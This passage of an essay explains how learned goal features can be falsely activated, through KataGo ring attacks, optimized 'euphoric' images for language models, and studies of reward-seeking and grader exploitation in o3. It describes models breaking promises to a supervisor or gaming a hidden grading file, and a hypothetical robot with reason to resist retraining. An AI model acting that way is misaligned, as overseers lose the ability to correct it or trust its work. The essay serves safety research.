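A channel can track the cheese without affecting the agent's behaviour, so the researchers tested whether the 11 channels influenced its moves. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the channels' values into its run on the first, and checked whether the most likely move at the separating square changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly by carrying the cheese's position, though they also carry a little other information. A new position will often call for the same turn,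 so the 40% figure understates the channels' influence.

Then they set one activation in one channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze, and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze, where there was no cheese, and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right, and the agent sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

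To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making each correct move along the direct path to a target square. This makes long and short paths comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, this per-step probability averaged 0.647 over all the squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, these values give a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of making no wrong move. The agent's chance of arriving is higher because it can recover from a wrong turn.

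Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network also track the cheese. Increasing the signal doesn't always help, either. The researchers computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

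These results show that an agent can pursue a place because a feature is active there, whether or not the place has the property that the feature tracked. They don't show that any input would have the same effect, because the researchers wrote the activation into the network by hand. The agent's view of the maze is 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. Images can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible patterns in a layer of 32,768 activations, and an edited pattern almost certainly isn't among them. Some image might produce a pattern close enough to have the same effect, but the game would have to be able to display it, and few such images are likely to exist when the game shows only walls, corridors and one piece of cheese.

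### Go programs that misjudge encircled groups

An opponent in the board game Go can produce a false activation using only legal moves. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, has a network with two main outputs. One suggests moves, and the other estimates the probability of winning from the current position. The program simulates many lines of play and favours moves that lead to positions with high estimates. The estimate is thus a goal feature, and the property it tracks is KataGo winning. The network learned to make this estimate from games that KataGo played against itself.

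In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights. Its first successful strategy, against KataGo playing without search, got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, that attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

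They then trained an attacker against the version with the rule. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A high estimate is arguably fair early in the game, when a good player could still save the ring, but it is a false activation once the ring can no longer be saved.

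The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulated line of play), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so its victories come from KataGo's error rather than from strong play.

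Unlike the robot planners, whose world models sometimes predicted the wrong outcome, KataGo simulates moves under the exact rules of Go, so its predictions about the board are never wrong. Its search fails because it evaluates the resulting positions with the same faulty estimate. More search helps, presumably because some of the simulated lines then reach the capture.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed or broken. In layer 26, a few channels responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable trend. Training a version of KataGo on ring positions changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that these channels are involved in the error, but the researchers did not edit them to see whether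 KataGo's judgement would change, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attacker that targets a model's internal representation directly. It uses a probe to read the board position from the model's activations, then picks the legal move that makes this reading most wrong.

The ring is more like the glass bead than like static, because it belongs to a broad class of objects that people can recognize and make. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, the researcher beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

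### Attempts to repair the Go programs

Such an error should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules determine who won, an attacker has few options per turn, and people can explain the trap to a beginner. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits.

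But an attacker can train too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two others against freshly trained attackers. For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. This resembles the way VICE turns a robot's false successes into examples of failure. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

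The table combines the new results with those of Wang and colleagues. Each row gives an attacker's win rate against one version of KataGo. Each attacker used some form of the ring strategy and had trained against that version or a closely related one.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no training on rings | 1,000,000 | 82% |
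| May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. One attacker won 81% of its games against the network from the nine-round defence when that network used 512 visits, already enough for superhuman play, but only 4% when it used 4,096. But training the attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network, so an attack still required much less computing power than a defence.

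The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, which rules out the convolutional design as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter a dangerous ring, so it would lose few games by misjudging rings, much as misjudging glass mattered little for the robot when glass was rare in training.

Training on rings didn't cure the problem. The new attackers changed the size of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it. People find these versions about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo's networks learned from one version carried over poorly to the next. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs still don't represent the ring as a shape, which amateurs easily learn to do. Similarly, the diamond robot might still accept oval glass beads after its engineers trained it to reject round ones.

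They also found a different weakness in the network from December 2023. An attacker could get KataGo to give up two stones in a position where it needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade that capture. KataGo made this mistake even though one of the network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search. Removing one class of false activations therefore doesn't guarantee that there are no others.

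### Inputs that language models say they prefer

In Go, the final score shows whether the estimate was right. Researchers can also summarize a language model's choices as a score, but nobody has an independent way to check whether a preference is correct, so it is harder to say when a high score is a false activation.

Ren, Li and colleagues measured functional wellbeing in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). This is their term for behaviour that looks as though some experiences are good for a model and others bad. They take no position on whether the models are conscious. As the philosopher Iwan Williams describes the method in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they showed a model two conversations, formatted as though it had taken part in both, and required it to answer A or B when asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They also collected choices between images and between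 audio clips, and tested 56 models.

From many such choices, they fitted a score for each option. Their statistical model treats the value of option i as a normal variable with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The probability that the language model picks A over B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the language model picks A 92% of the time. The formula predicted real choices with 84.6% accuracy. In twelve models with public weights, simple probes that read the score from hidden states did almost as well, with 82.9%. Something inside these models evidently carries the information.

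The researchers then searched for inputs that score as high as possible, which they call euphorics. For images, they started with a 256 × 256 picture of random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient ascent. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, follows one search on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a model that accepts images and text. The score began near −2, passed that of the best natural image at about step 75 of 500, and levelled off near +4.5.

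The optimized images look like coloured static to people, but the models describe kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies. When models ranked the images alongside 644 short texts, they placed the images above 97% to 100% of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends".

Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* describes a text generator trained by reinforcement learning. Its output is readable. One text it produced for Qwen 2.5 72B begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze, sound of children's laughter nearby" and goes on to mention bread, tea and friends. The same source reports that models preferred such cosy afternoons to curing cancer, and that in some contrived comparisons they chose the text over saving a human life.

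Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the search used only choices between A and B. But according to the walk-through, the images also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 on a 1-to-7 scale and made their free writing more cheerful. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, so the images had not simply made the models malfunction.

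The images also affected models' choices. In one experiment, a model picked repeatedly among four options without knowing beforehand what each would show. One led to optimized images, one to pleasant natural images, and two to unpleasant images. After trying each option, the three models tested picked the optimized images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time over 100 rounds, compared with 25% for random picking. The experimenters had supplied the images, so this doesn't show whether a model would seek such inputs unprompted. In another experiment, they offered the images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, and compliance usually rose by less than 5 percentage points.

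An image optimized for one model had little or no effect on others. The metamers that Feather and colleagues made from image networks behaved similarly, and testing inputs on a second model should be an easy check here too. A second model is unlikely to rank the first model's static above curing cancer, but it might well rank the cosy afternoon much as the first model did.

### Three readings of the preference scores

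The images may activate a preference feature without containing its usual object. The models' descriptions are the best evidence for this. If a model describes kittens where there is only noise, its features for kittens are probably active, and a liking for kittens would explain why it prefers the image. The model would then be misperceiving the image, but its preference would be ordinary. This reading also explains why the other measures moved. A model that registers kittens and a laughing baby should rate the experience as happy and write cheerfully about it, whether or not it has a single internal quantity for wellbeing. A mistake about the picture would therefore produce the same agreement between measures that Ren and colleagues take as evidence for a shared underlying construct.

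A mistake about the picture can't fully explain the results, because the optimized images scored higher than the best natural ones. The search must have pushed some features beyond the levels that real scenes produce, as the search on CLIP did. Williams suggests that the inputs resemble drugs less than superstimuli, which are exaggerated triggers that attract an animal more strongly than their natural counterparts do.

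This interpretation fits the texts poorly. The model reads the description of a cosy afternoon correctly, and that description isn't a fake version of something else. The sentence about curing cancer that it is compared with is also only a description.

The Center for AI Safety reads the results differently. In its newsletter item on the work, also titled *AI Wellbeing*, it says that the optimized inputs reveal "alien preferences" and warns against maximizing what AI systems prefer. On this view, the models prefer certain kinds of static and certain paragraphs to the end of cancer, and they are not making a mistake. People find this strange only because they like other things. When the models chose repeatedly among four options, they kept returning to the static after seeing what it was, which supports this view.

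To separate these readings, one could tell a model that the picture is machine-made noise with no kittens in it, check that it can repeat this correctly, and offer the choice again. If it still picks the noise, a real preference for the noise becomes more plausible. If it switches, the noise was probably standing in for kittens. However, a model might switch only because the explanation suggests that it should.

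The third possibility is that the forced choice creates the preference. A model that has to answer A or B will produce a ranking even if it cares about neither. The answer also depends on the question. A person asked which of two passages made them happier might reasonably pick the description of warm sunlight over a bare statement that cancer is cured, without valuing an afternoon above millions of lives. Williams notes that the question presupposes that the model can be happy or sad, which may prompt it to play a character who can. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, similarly says in Gioino's article that it is unclear whether a system is expressing feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

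The answers that Ren and colleagues recorded are too coherent to be random, but a model playing a character well would give equally coherent answers. The stronger reply to this objection is that some of the evidence doesn't come from asking about happiness. The models learned which of the four options led to which images, and then acted on what they had learned. In a separate test, models with a tool for ending conversations used it more in conversations with low scores. Williams finds the second result less convincing than it first appears. The correlation was much stronger in some models than in others, and models may end a conversation because they learned in training that its topic is inappropriate, which would also lead them to report being less happy about it.

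Williams concluded more broadly in October 2026 that neither this study nor two related ones establish states that work like pleasure and displeasure. The results are compatible with preferences, judgements about what is valuable, beliefs about a character's feelings, and role-play. *AI Wellbeing* also reports no experiment in which the researchers altered the internal score and watched the choices change, so the probes show only that the information is present. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic that such work can succeed. It proposes attributing such a state only if several measures of it agree and the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. It adds that a model fine-tuned to change the state should still differ from the original model when both receive the same conversation. The optimized images do reasonably well on agreement, and the choice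 among four options gives some support on prediction. The last test doesn't apply to them because they change a model's input, not its weights.

A false activation doesn't require anything like pleasure. An input could falsely activate even a role-played preference, because a model that acts out a liking for kittens still picks the kittens. The critique is a stronger objection to the claim that one internal feature is responsible.

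The closest evidence on that point comes from a 2026 experiment by Gilg and colleagues, which Williams discusses. They found a direction in a model's activations that tracked its preferences between tasks. Pushing Gemma-3-27B's activations along this direction made it choose tasks it would otherwise have rejected. The same intervention had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the direction is at most part of the mechanism. The preferences also changed with the character the model was playing, which favours the role-play account. None of these studies combined this method with optimized images. If the optimized images strongly activated such a direction, and suppressing it removed the models' preference for the static, the evidence for a false activation would be about as direct as it is for the cheese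 channels, and it would come from an actual input rather than an edit to the activations.

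## Whether an agent would seek such inputs itself

In most of the cases so far, something other than the agent did the searching. Attackers altered goal images, experimenters optimized pictures of static, and training programs reinforced whatever scored well. An agent that plans ahead might do the searching itself, with no attacker involved. The argument that it would runs as follows:

1. The agent judges possible plans with features it has learned.
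2. Those features have false activations, some of which score at least as high as the real thing.
3. The agent's planner searches for plans with high scores.
4. Given enough search, the agent will therefore find a plan that leads to false activations, and carry it out.

Suppose the diamond robot's score is now the number of objects on its tray that activate the goal feature. It has 1,000 coins to spend, a diamond costs 100, and a glass bead costs 1. Buying diamonds scores 10 and buying beads scores 1,000, so a planner that considers both plans buys the beads. None of the premises in this argument holds for every agent.

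### Agents that plan, and features that fail

Some agents never compare plans. The maze runner moves toward whatever activates its cheese feature, and a language model that only imitates text picks one token after another. Such an agent may follow an input that falsely activates a feature if it encounters one, but it has no procedure for seeking one out. Other agents do compare plans. PlaNet and KataGo score predicted outcomes before they act, and a language model working as an agent can write down several plans and compare them.

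The second premise might become false as agents improve. More capable networks could have features with fewer errors, and a capable robot could look up what a diamond is and learn that glass isn't made of carbon.

Evidence up to 2023 gave little reason to hope that features would improve by themselves. In the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI wrote that they knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. One of the best defences with a mathematical guarantee correctly classified 77.8% of photographs under a tiny permitted change, but only 54.6% when the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to people. The best classifier on unaltered photographs got 91.0% right. The researchers guessed that there was a 20% chance the problem would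 be solved before AI became powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance it never would be. They counted it as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which is a much lower bar than a system never accepting an input that lacks the property its feature tracked.

Learning what glass is may not help either, because it doesn't have to change the robot's goal. After reading a chemistry book, the robot may correctly predict that a bead is soft and contains no carbon lattice, while hardness still has zero weight in its score. Similarly, sweetness was a good sign of energy in food for most of human history, yet people who know that an artificial sweetener has no calories still enjoy it, and may buy it because it has none. Whether the robot treats the chemistry as a correction depends on whether its goal is "whatever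 diamonds really are" or "whatever activates this feature", and training on diamonds and pebbles rewards both goals equally.

### Judging plans and hunting for high scores

People often compare plans without looking for errors in their own judgement. Someone choosing among three flats takes the one that seems best. Because they want a good place to live, they don't commission the most persuasive advertisement anyone could write and then rent whichever flat it advertises.

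The main objection to the third premise starts from the difference between a robot that wants diamonds and one that wants a plan its evaluator rates as highly as possible. Both fetch diamonds in training. The robot that wants high ratings has a reason to look for mistakes in its evaluator. The robot that wants diamonds uses its evaluator to compare a few ways of getting them. It predicts that exploiting a mistake would bring it no diamonds, so it doesn't pursue the idea. It can still be fooled, for example by a dealer selling glass, but it doesn't seek out inputs that would fool it.

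On this view, the danger comes from particular designs. In one, engineers train an agent to seek a high grade from an evaluator, such as a model of what a person would approve. In another, the agent considers every possible plan and takes the one with the highest rating. In both, one part of the system searches for errors in another part, which must therefore have none. Even a grader for a goal as simple as fetching a single diamond would have to rate correctly plans that nobody has imagined. According to the objection, engineers should therefore avoid these designs and stop trying to build a grader without errors.

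The earlier calculation for best-of-n sampling applies to plans too. If an agent considers n plans, and a fraction q of the plans it tends to think of lead to a high-scoring fake, the chance that it chooses a fake is at most

n × q.

The risk is therefore small if fakes are rare and the agent considers only a few plans. An agent that bases its plans on ones that worked before may also have a much smaller q than one that tries random sequences of movements. The objection is convincing for agents that consider a moderate number of familiar plans. The replies give reasons to expect q or n to grow.

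### Why an ordinary plan can lead to glass

The diamond-loving robot rejects a plan that it recognizes as fooling itself, but it may not recognize the plan to buy beads as one. If its features count glass as diamond, then "go to the cheap stall and fill the tray" looks like an excellent way to get what it wants. A capable planner looks for better ways to get what the agent wants, so it already performs the kind of search the third premise describes, whether or not the agent thinks about its own evaluator.

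Diamonds and glass come from different places, so a robot has to do different things to get them. In training, the robot succeeded by visiting mines and jewellers, which strengthened the habits that led it there. When it needs more diamonds, those habits lead it to search for places that supply them, and it will think of mines and jewellers. Nothing in its history would lead it to consider glassworks. Each real diamond it finds strengthens the same habits further, so the robot could keep an imperfect concept of diamond for years without meeting an object that the concept misclassifies.

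This protects the robot well if it stays close to methods it has used before, but less well if it passes its goal to a general problem-solver and asks for the cheapest way to get as many clear, brilliant stones as possible. Sellers who hear that request will offer glass without being asked for it. People mostly want advanced agents to come up with plans that nobody taught them, so the protection probably weakens as agents become more capable.

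Training can also push q upward. In a design called actor–critic, one network (the actor) proposes actions, another (the critic) estimates how good they are, and training adjusts the actor toward whatever the critic rates highly. Suppose the critic slightly overrates blue diamonds. The actor then learns to prefer blue ones, and if someone later leaves a pot of blue paint in the workshop, a sufficiently flexible actor may paint its stones. It doesn't need to consult the critic then, because training has already passed on the critic's error. Training never reinforced painting, since there was no paint, but the preference for blue that it did reinforce may be enough to lead the actor to paint.

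### Agents that search harder

Considering one more plan usually helps, and costs little if computing is cheap. So if two companies sell diamond robots, we might expect the one whose robot searches harder to win. A search can be dangerous without being exhaustive. The usual response, that nobody could search every plan and that a sensible agent rules out most of them before it looks at any, is true but doesn't rule out this danger.

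For example, an agent might choose a future h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

where the sum covers every possible future h′, U is now the agent's own score, and the "temperature" T determines how strongly the agent favours high scores. Suppose a million honest plans score 10 each and a single fake scores 30. With T = 2, the agent picks the fake about 2% of the time. With T = 1, it picks the fake 99.8% of the time. For some kinds of world model, a program can draw from this distribution without listing the futures one by one, so a huge number of possible plans is no protection in itself. Engineers also have an ordinary reason to lower T, because a lower temperature makes the agent choose better among honest plans.

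The argument from competition is incomplete, because an agent that searches until it finds glass is worse at getting diamonds and outcompetes others only if its customers fail to notice. It would win easily if buyers judged stones by a photograph, but lose to a more restrained robot if they tested each one in a laboratory. Competition therefore favours harder search only while customers don't notice that the results are worse, and how easily they notice differs a lot between products. Buyers can check whether a program runs much more easily than whether a long report is right.

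### Training against an evaluator that has errors

An evaluator's errors can shape an agent even if the agent doesn't want high grades. Many proposals for making a powerful AI system safe use a helper network, such as a reward model or a tool that inspects the system for hidden goals. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how training the main system to score well with a helper that can be fooled becomes a search for the helper's errors, even if the main system doesn't know the helper exists. The search can be crude. In the Go experiments, an attacker that started from random weights was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a hardened version.

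The FAR.AI researchers used their own judgement, rather than measurements, to rate several approaches by how well the main system could exploit its helper and how strong its incentive to do so would be.

| How engineers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a reward model during training | Medium | High | High |
| To help people judge work they can't check alone | Medium | High | High |
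| As a source of examples to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| As an imitator that answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| To audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A main system trained by imitation only has to match the demonstrations, so it gains nothing from a strange input that the helper overrates. But it tends to stop at about human performance. An imitator that consults copies of itself can go further, and it has a reason to avoid questions that would make the copies fail, although one bad answer can spread to everything that depends on it. Auditing looks fairly safe because the main system gets no reward for passing. But a company that has spent a great deal on a system will probably adjust it and try again after a failed audit, and repeating this selects for systems that pass.

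The most practical reply is that people can keep labelling the system's newest output and updating the reward model, as in the repeated rounds that Gao and colleagues considered. The reward model then only has to be right about what the current policy produces, and mostly right about what the policy might produce before the next batch of labels, rather than right about every possible input. Its errors would require extra labelling but would hardly be catastrophic.

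The number of corrections needed depends on how well each one generalizes. Suppose there are a million kinds of fake. If each correction removes half of those that remain, about 20 corrections leave only one. If each removes only the kind that someone labelled, the engineers need a million. The Go programs were closer to the second case, since training on one arrangement of the ring carried over poorly to others. Physical robots trained with human answers and VICE were closer to the first, since a few dozen answers per task were enough.

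Fresh labels also have to arrive in time. The FAR.AI researchers worry that the main system will exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or will learn to fool the people. An exploit might also earn reward for a while and train a habit that later corrections only teach the system to hide. To avoid this, engineers could use the corrected reward model to retrain a copy of the main system saved before the exploit, so that the final system would never have received reward for it. This takes more computing and still relies on someone noticing the exploit.

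### Judging predicted outcomes by present values

An agent might also go wrong by interfering with its own evaluation. This problem has a partial solution, but it doesn't extend to glass. Suppose a robot predicts its future score and acts to raise it. If it could rewire its scoring program to print 1 forever, it would predict a perfect score from doing so and rewire it. Engineers can remove this incentive by having the robot score each predicted future with its current program. The tray is empty in the future where the robot rewires the program, so the current program scores that future 0.

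*Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay about how to give an agent goals in the outside world, calls this an observation-utility agent. The essay uses the example of a machine that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If its classifier reads camera images, scoring with the present classifier isn't enough, because the machine could play a video of a bridge in front of its camera and the present classifier would accept the predicted images. Engineers can add such videos to the examples of failure, but they can't think of every trick in advance, especially if the rest of the machine keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

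A better design applies the classifier to the state of a learned world model instead of to the camera input. The machine first learns this model by predicting what will happen in its surroundings. This is close to the model-based utility functions that Hibbard proposed. A plan to play the video now fails for the right reason, because the predicted world contains a screen and no bridge.

For the diamond robot, the designs give these scores to four plans:

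| Plan | Predicted future score | Present score of predicted image | Present score of predicted world, ignoring hardness | Present score of predicted world, using hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewire the scoring program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hang a photograph of a diamond over the lens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Put a glass bead on the tray | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Once the robot applies its present values to the world it predicts, it gains nothing from rewiring or photographs. The bead still meets the criterion in every column except the last. Fetching it involves no tampering, and the robot correctly predicts that a clear, shining stone will lie on the tray. With enough resources, the robot could fill a warehouse or a planet with glass and still succeed by its own standard.

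An agent that judges futures by its present values defends whatever goal it has, even one its designers got slightly wrong. Suppose the engineers offer to retrain the robot so that glass no longer counts. The robot predicts that, after retraining, it would spend its 1,000 coins on 10 diamonds. Its present feature gives that future a score of 10 and a future full of beads a score of 1,000. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid the retraining, and the same reason stops it from rewiring itself.

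Labels create another difficulty. *Stable Pointers to Value II* points out that "a bridge" and "one of the situations that people labelled as a bridge in this training set" fit the labels equally well. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the second definition, which is wrong, fits better. More examples can't separate the two, because the wrong definition automatically agrees with whatever label each new example receives. The essay suggests also asking people about imaginary cases, such as a world that contains bridges but nobody to label them. The machine would then have to explain its model of the world in terms that people understand, and the essay treats that as a large unsolved problem.

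### What reinforcement learning has produced so far

This leaves open what kind of agent training tends to produce. The best evidence is about reward-seeking in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's answers, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. The researchers are at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden or deceptive behaviour.

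This trait is hard to see in ordinary use because a model that cares about the grader and one that cares about the developers' wishes give the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy read, for instance, that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same job and compared their behavior. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a model might disbelieve it or recognize that it was being tested.

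They applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor something and could finish its work only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
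|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about completion hardly changed its behaviour, while those about honesty changed it greatly. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they all made honesty more prominent. The differences between the two sets are therefore more informative than the individual rates.

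The table compares only two versions, too few to establish a steady trend, but the researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations on more versions. In these evaluations, the invented preferences were harmless matters of style, such as using double quotation marks. On average, the model sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training went on, though the increase varied between evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just more obedient to whatever it had read. In another experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

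The result doesn't seem to hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a project for a short course, and the model may have lacked the trait or simply not absorbed the documents' content. Still, the failure is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

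One possible reason for such differences is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that happen to earn reward, and suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it starts out very rare. As a rough illustration, suppose each round of training in an environment doubles the weight of every strategy that works there. Each habit works in only one environment and starts with a weight of 1, while reward-seeking works in all of them and starts at one in a billion. After 40 rounds split evenly between two environments, each habit has a weight of about a million and reward-seeking has about 1,100. If the 40 rounds are spread over 20 environments, each habit has a weight of only 4, while reward-seeking still has 1,100. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference between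 o3 and Olmo 3.

Other recent work tries to measure these pressures directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training makes each kind of behaviour more common in proportion to its reward, the change in a trait's average level is

Cov(reward, trait) / average reward.

Suppose a tenth of the robot's attempts have some trait and earn a reward of 1.2, while the others earn 1.0. The covariance between the trait and reward is 0.018 and the average reward is 1.02, so the trait's share rises from 10% to about 11.8%. In the paper's constructed test, the equation tracked the trait's rise and fall very well. The test also confirmed that a trait that never appears can't spread, however much reward it would have earned. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from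 OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It divides the change in a trait into separate training pressures, so that developers could find out which one makes an unwanted trait more common.

The rule about absent traits supports the defender of the diamond-loving robot, because training without glass can't have selected for fetching glass. But training with only real diamonds could still have selected for a broader trait, such as looking for whatever raises the score with the least effort. A robot with that trait would fetch glass the first time it was available. So the answer depends on how general the selected traits are, and the results on o3 are some evidence that long training can select for fairly general ones.

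Training can also lead a model to exploit its own judgement. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights on the grades it gave its own answers, from 0 to 9. When grading, the model was directly rewarded only for giving a valid number, not for being generous. After 600 steps, the 60 runs produced very different outputs, including claims of human feelings, expressions of love for the universe, and hyphenated nonsense. In at least one run, the model's answers just said that they were complete and deserved full marks. Like the handwritten "iPod" label, such text claims a good grade without containing the work that would earn it. Training produced these answers, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model sought out the weakness in its own grading. Zhong presents the work as a toy project.

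### From seeking approval to seeking false activations

The results on o3 don't imply that models will seek inputs that falsely activate their own features, as the diamond robot example shows. Suppose engineers repeat the experiment with three robots, giving each one documents about what the laboratory accepts, and glass is always easier to get than diamond.

| Robot | Believes the laboratory accepts glass | Believes the laboratory rejects glass |
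|---|---|---|
| Wants diamonds and can recognize them | Brings diamond | Brings diamond |
| Wants the laboratory's approval | Brings glass | Brings diamond |
| Has a goal feature that counts glass as diamond | Brings glass | Brings glass |

The experiment detects differences in behavior between the two columns, so it identifies only the robot that wants approval. The robot with the faulty feature behaves the same way in both columns and would look as free of reward-seeking as the robot that does everything right. A low score on this test is therefore not evidence that a model's goal features are sound.

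Reward-seeking also matters because it makes the third premise true of the agent's own motives. An error in the laboratory's equipment hinders a robot that wants diamonds but can help one that wants approval, which gives the second robot reason to find out which cut of glass the equipment accepts as diamond. In a similar example from Højmark and colleagues, a model found a hidden file that would grade its program and added an unrelated piece of code because the file checked for it. They chose the example for illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Across their targeted tests, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Some of those actions must have come without written reasoning about a grader, so reading a model's reasoning would not catch them all.

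A model may also seek approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. It would then have no reason to seek out the grader's errors once the grader could no longer affect it. The experiments can't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake, since both kinds of model behave the same way while someone is grading them.

A model whose only goal is approval must still infer from its inputs whether a grader is present and what that grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues note that current models sometimes seem to get this wrong. A model that keeps trying to please an absent grader is responding to a false activation that it did not seek.
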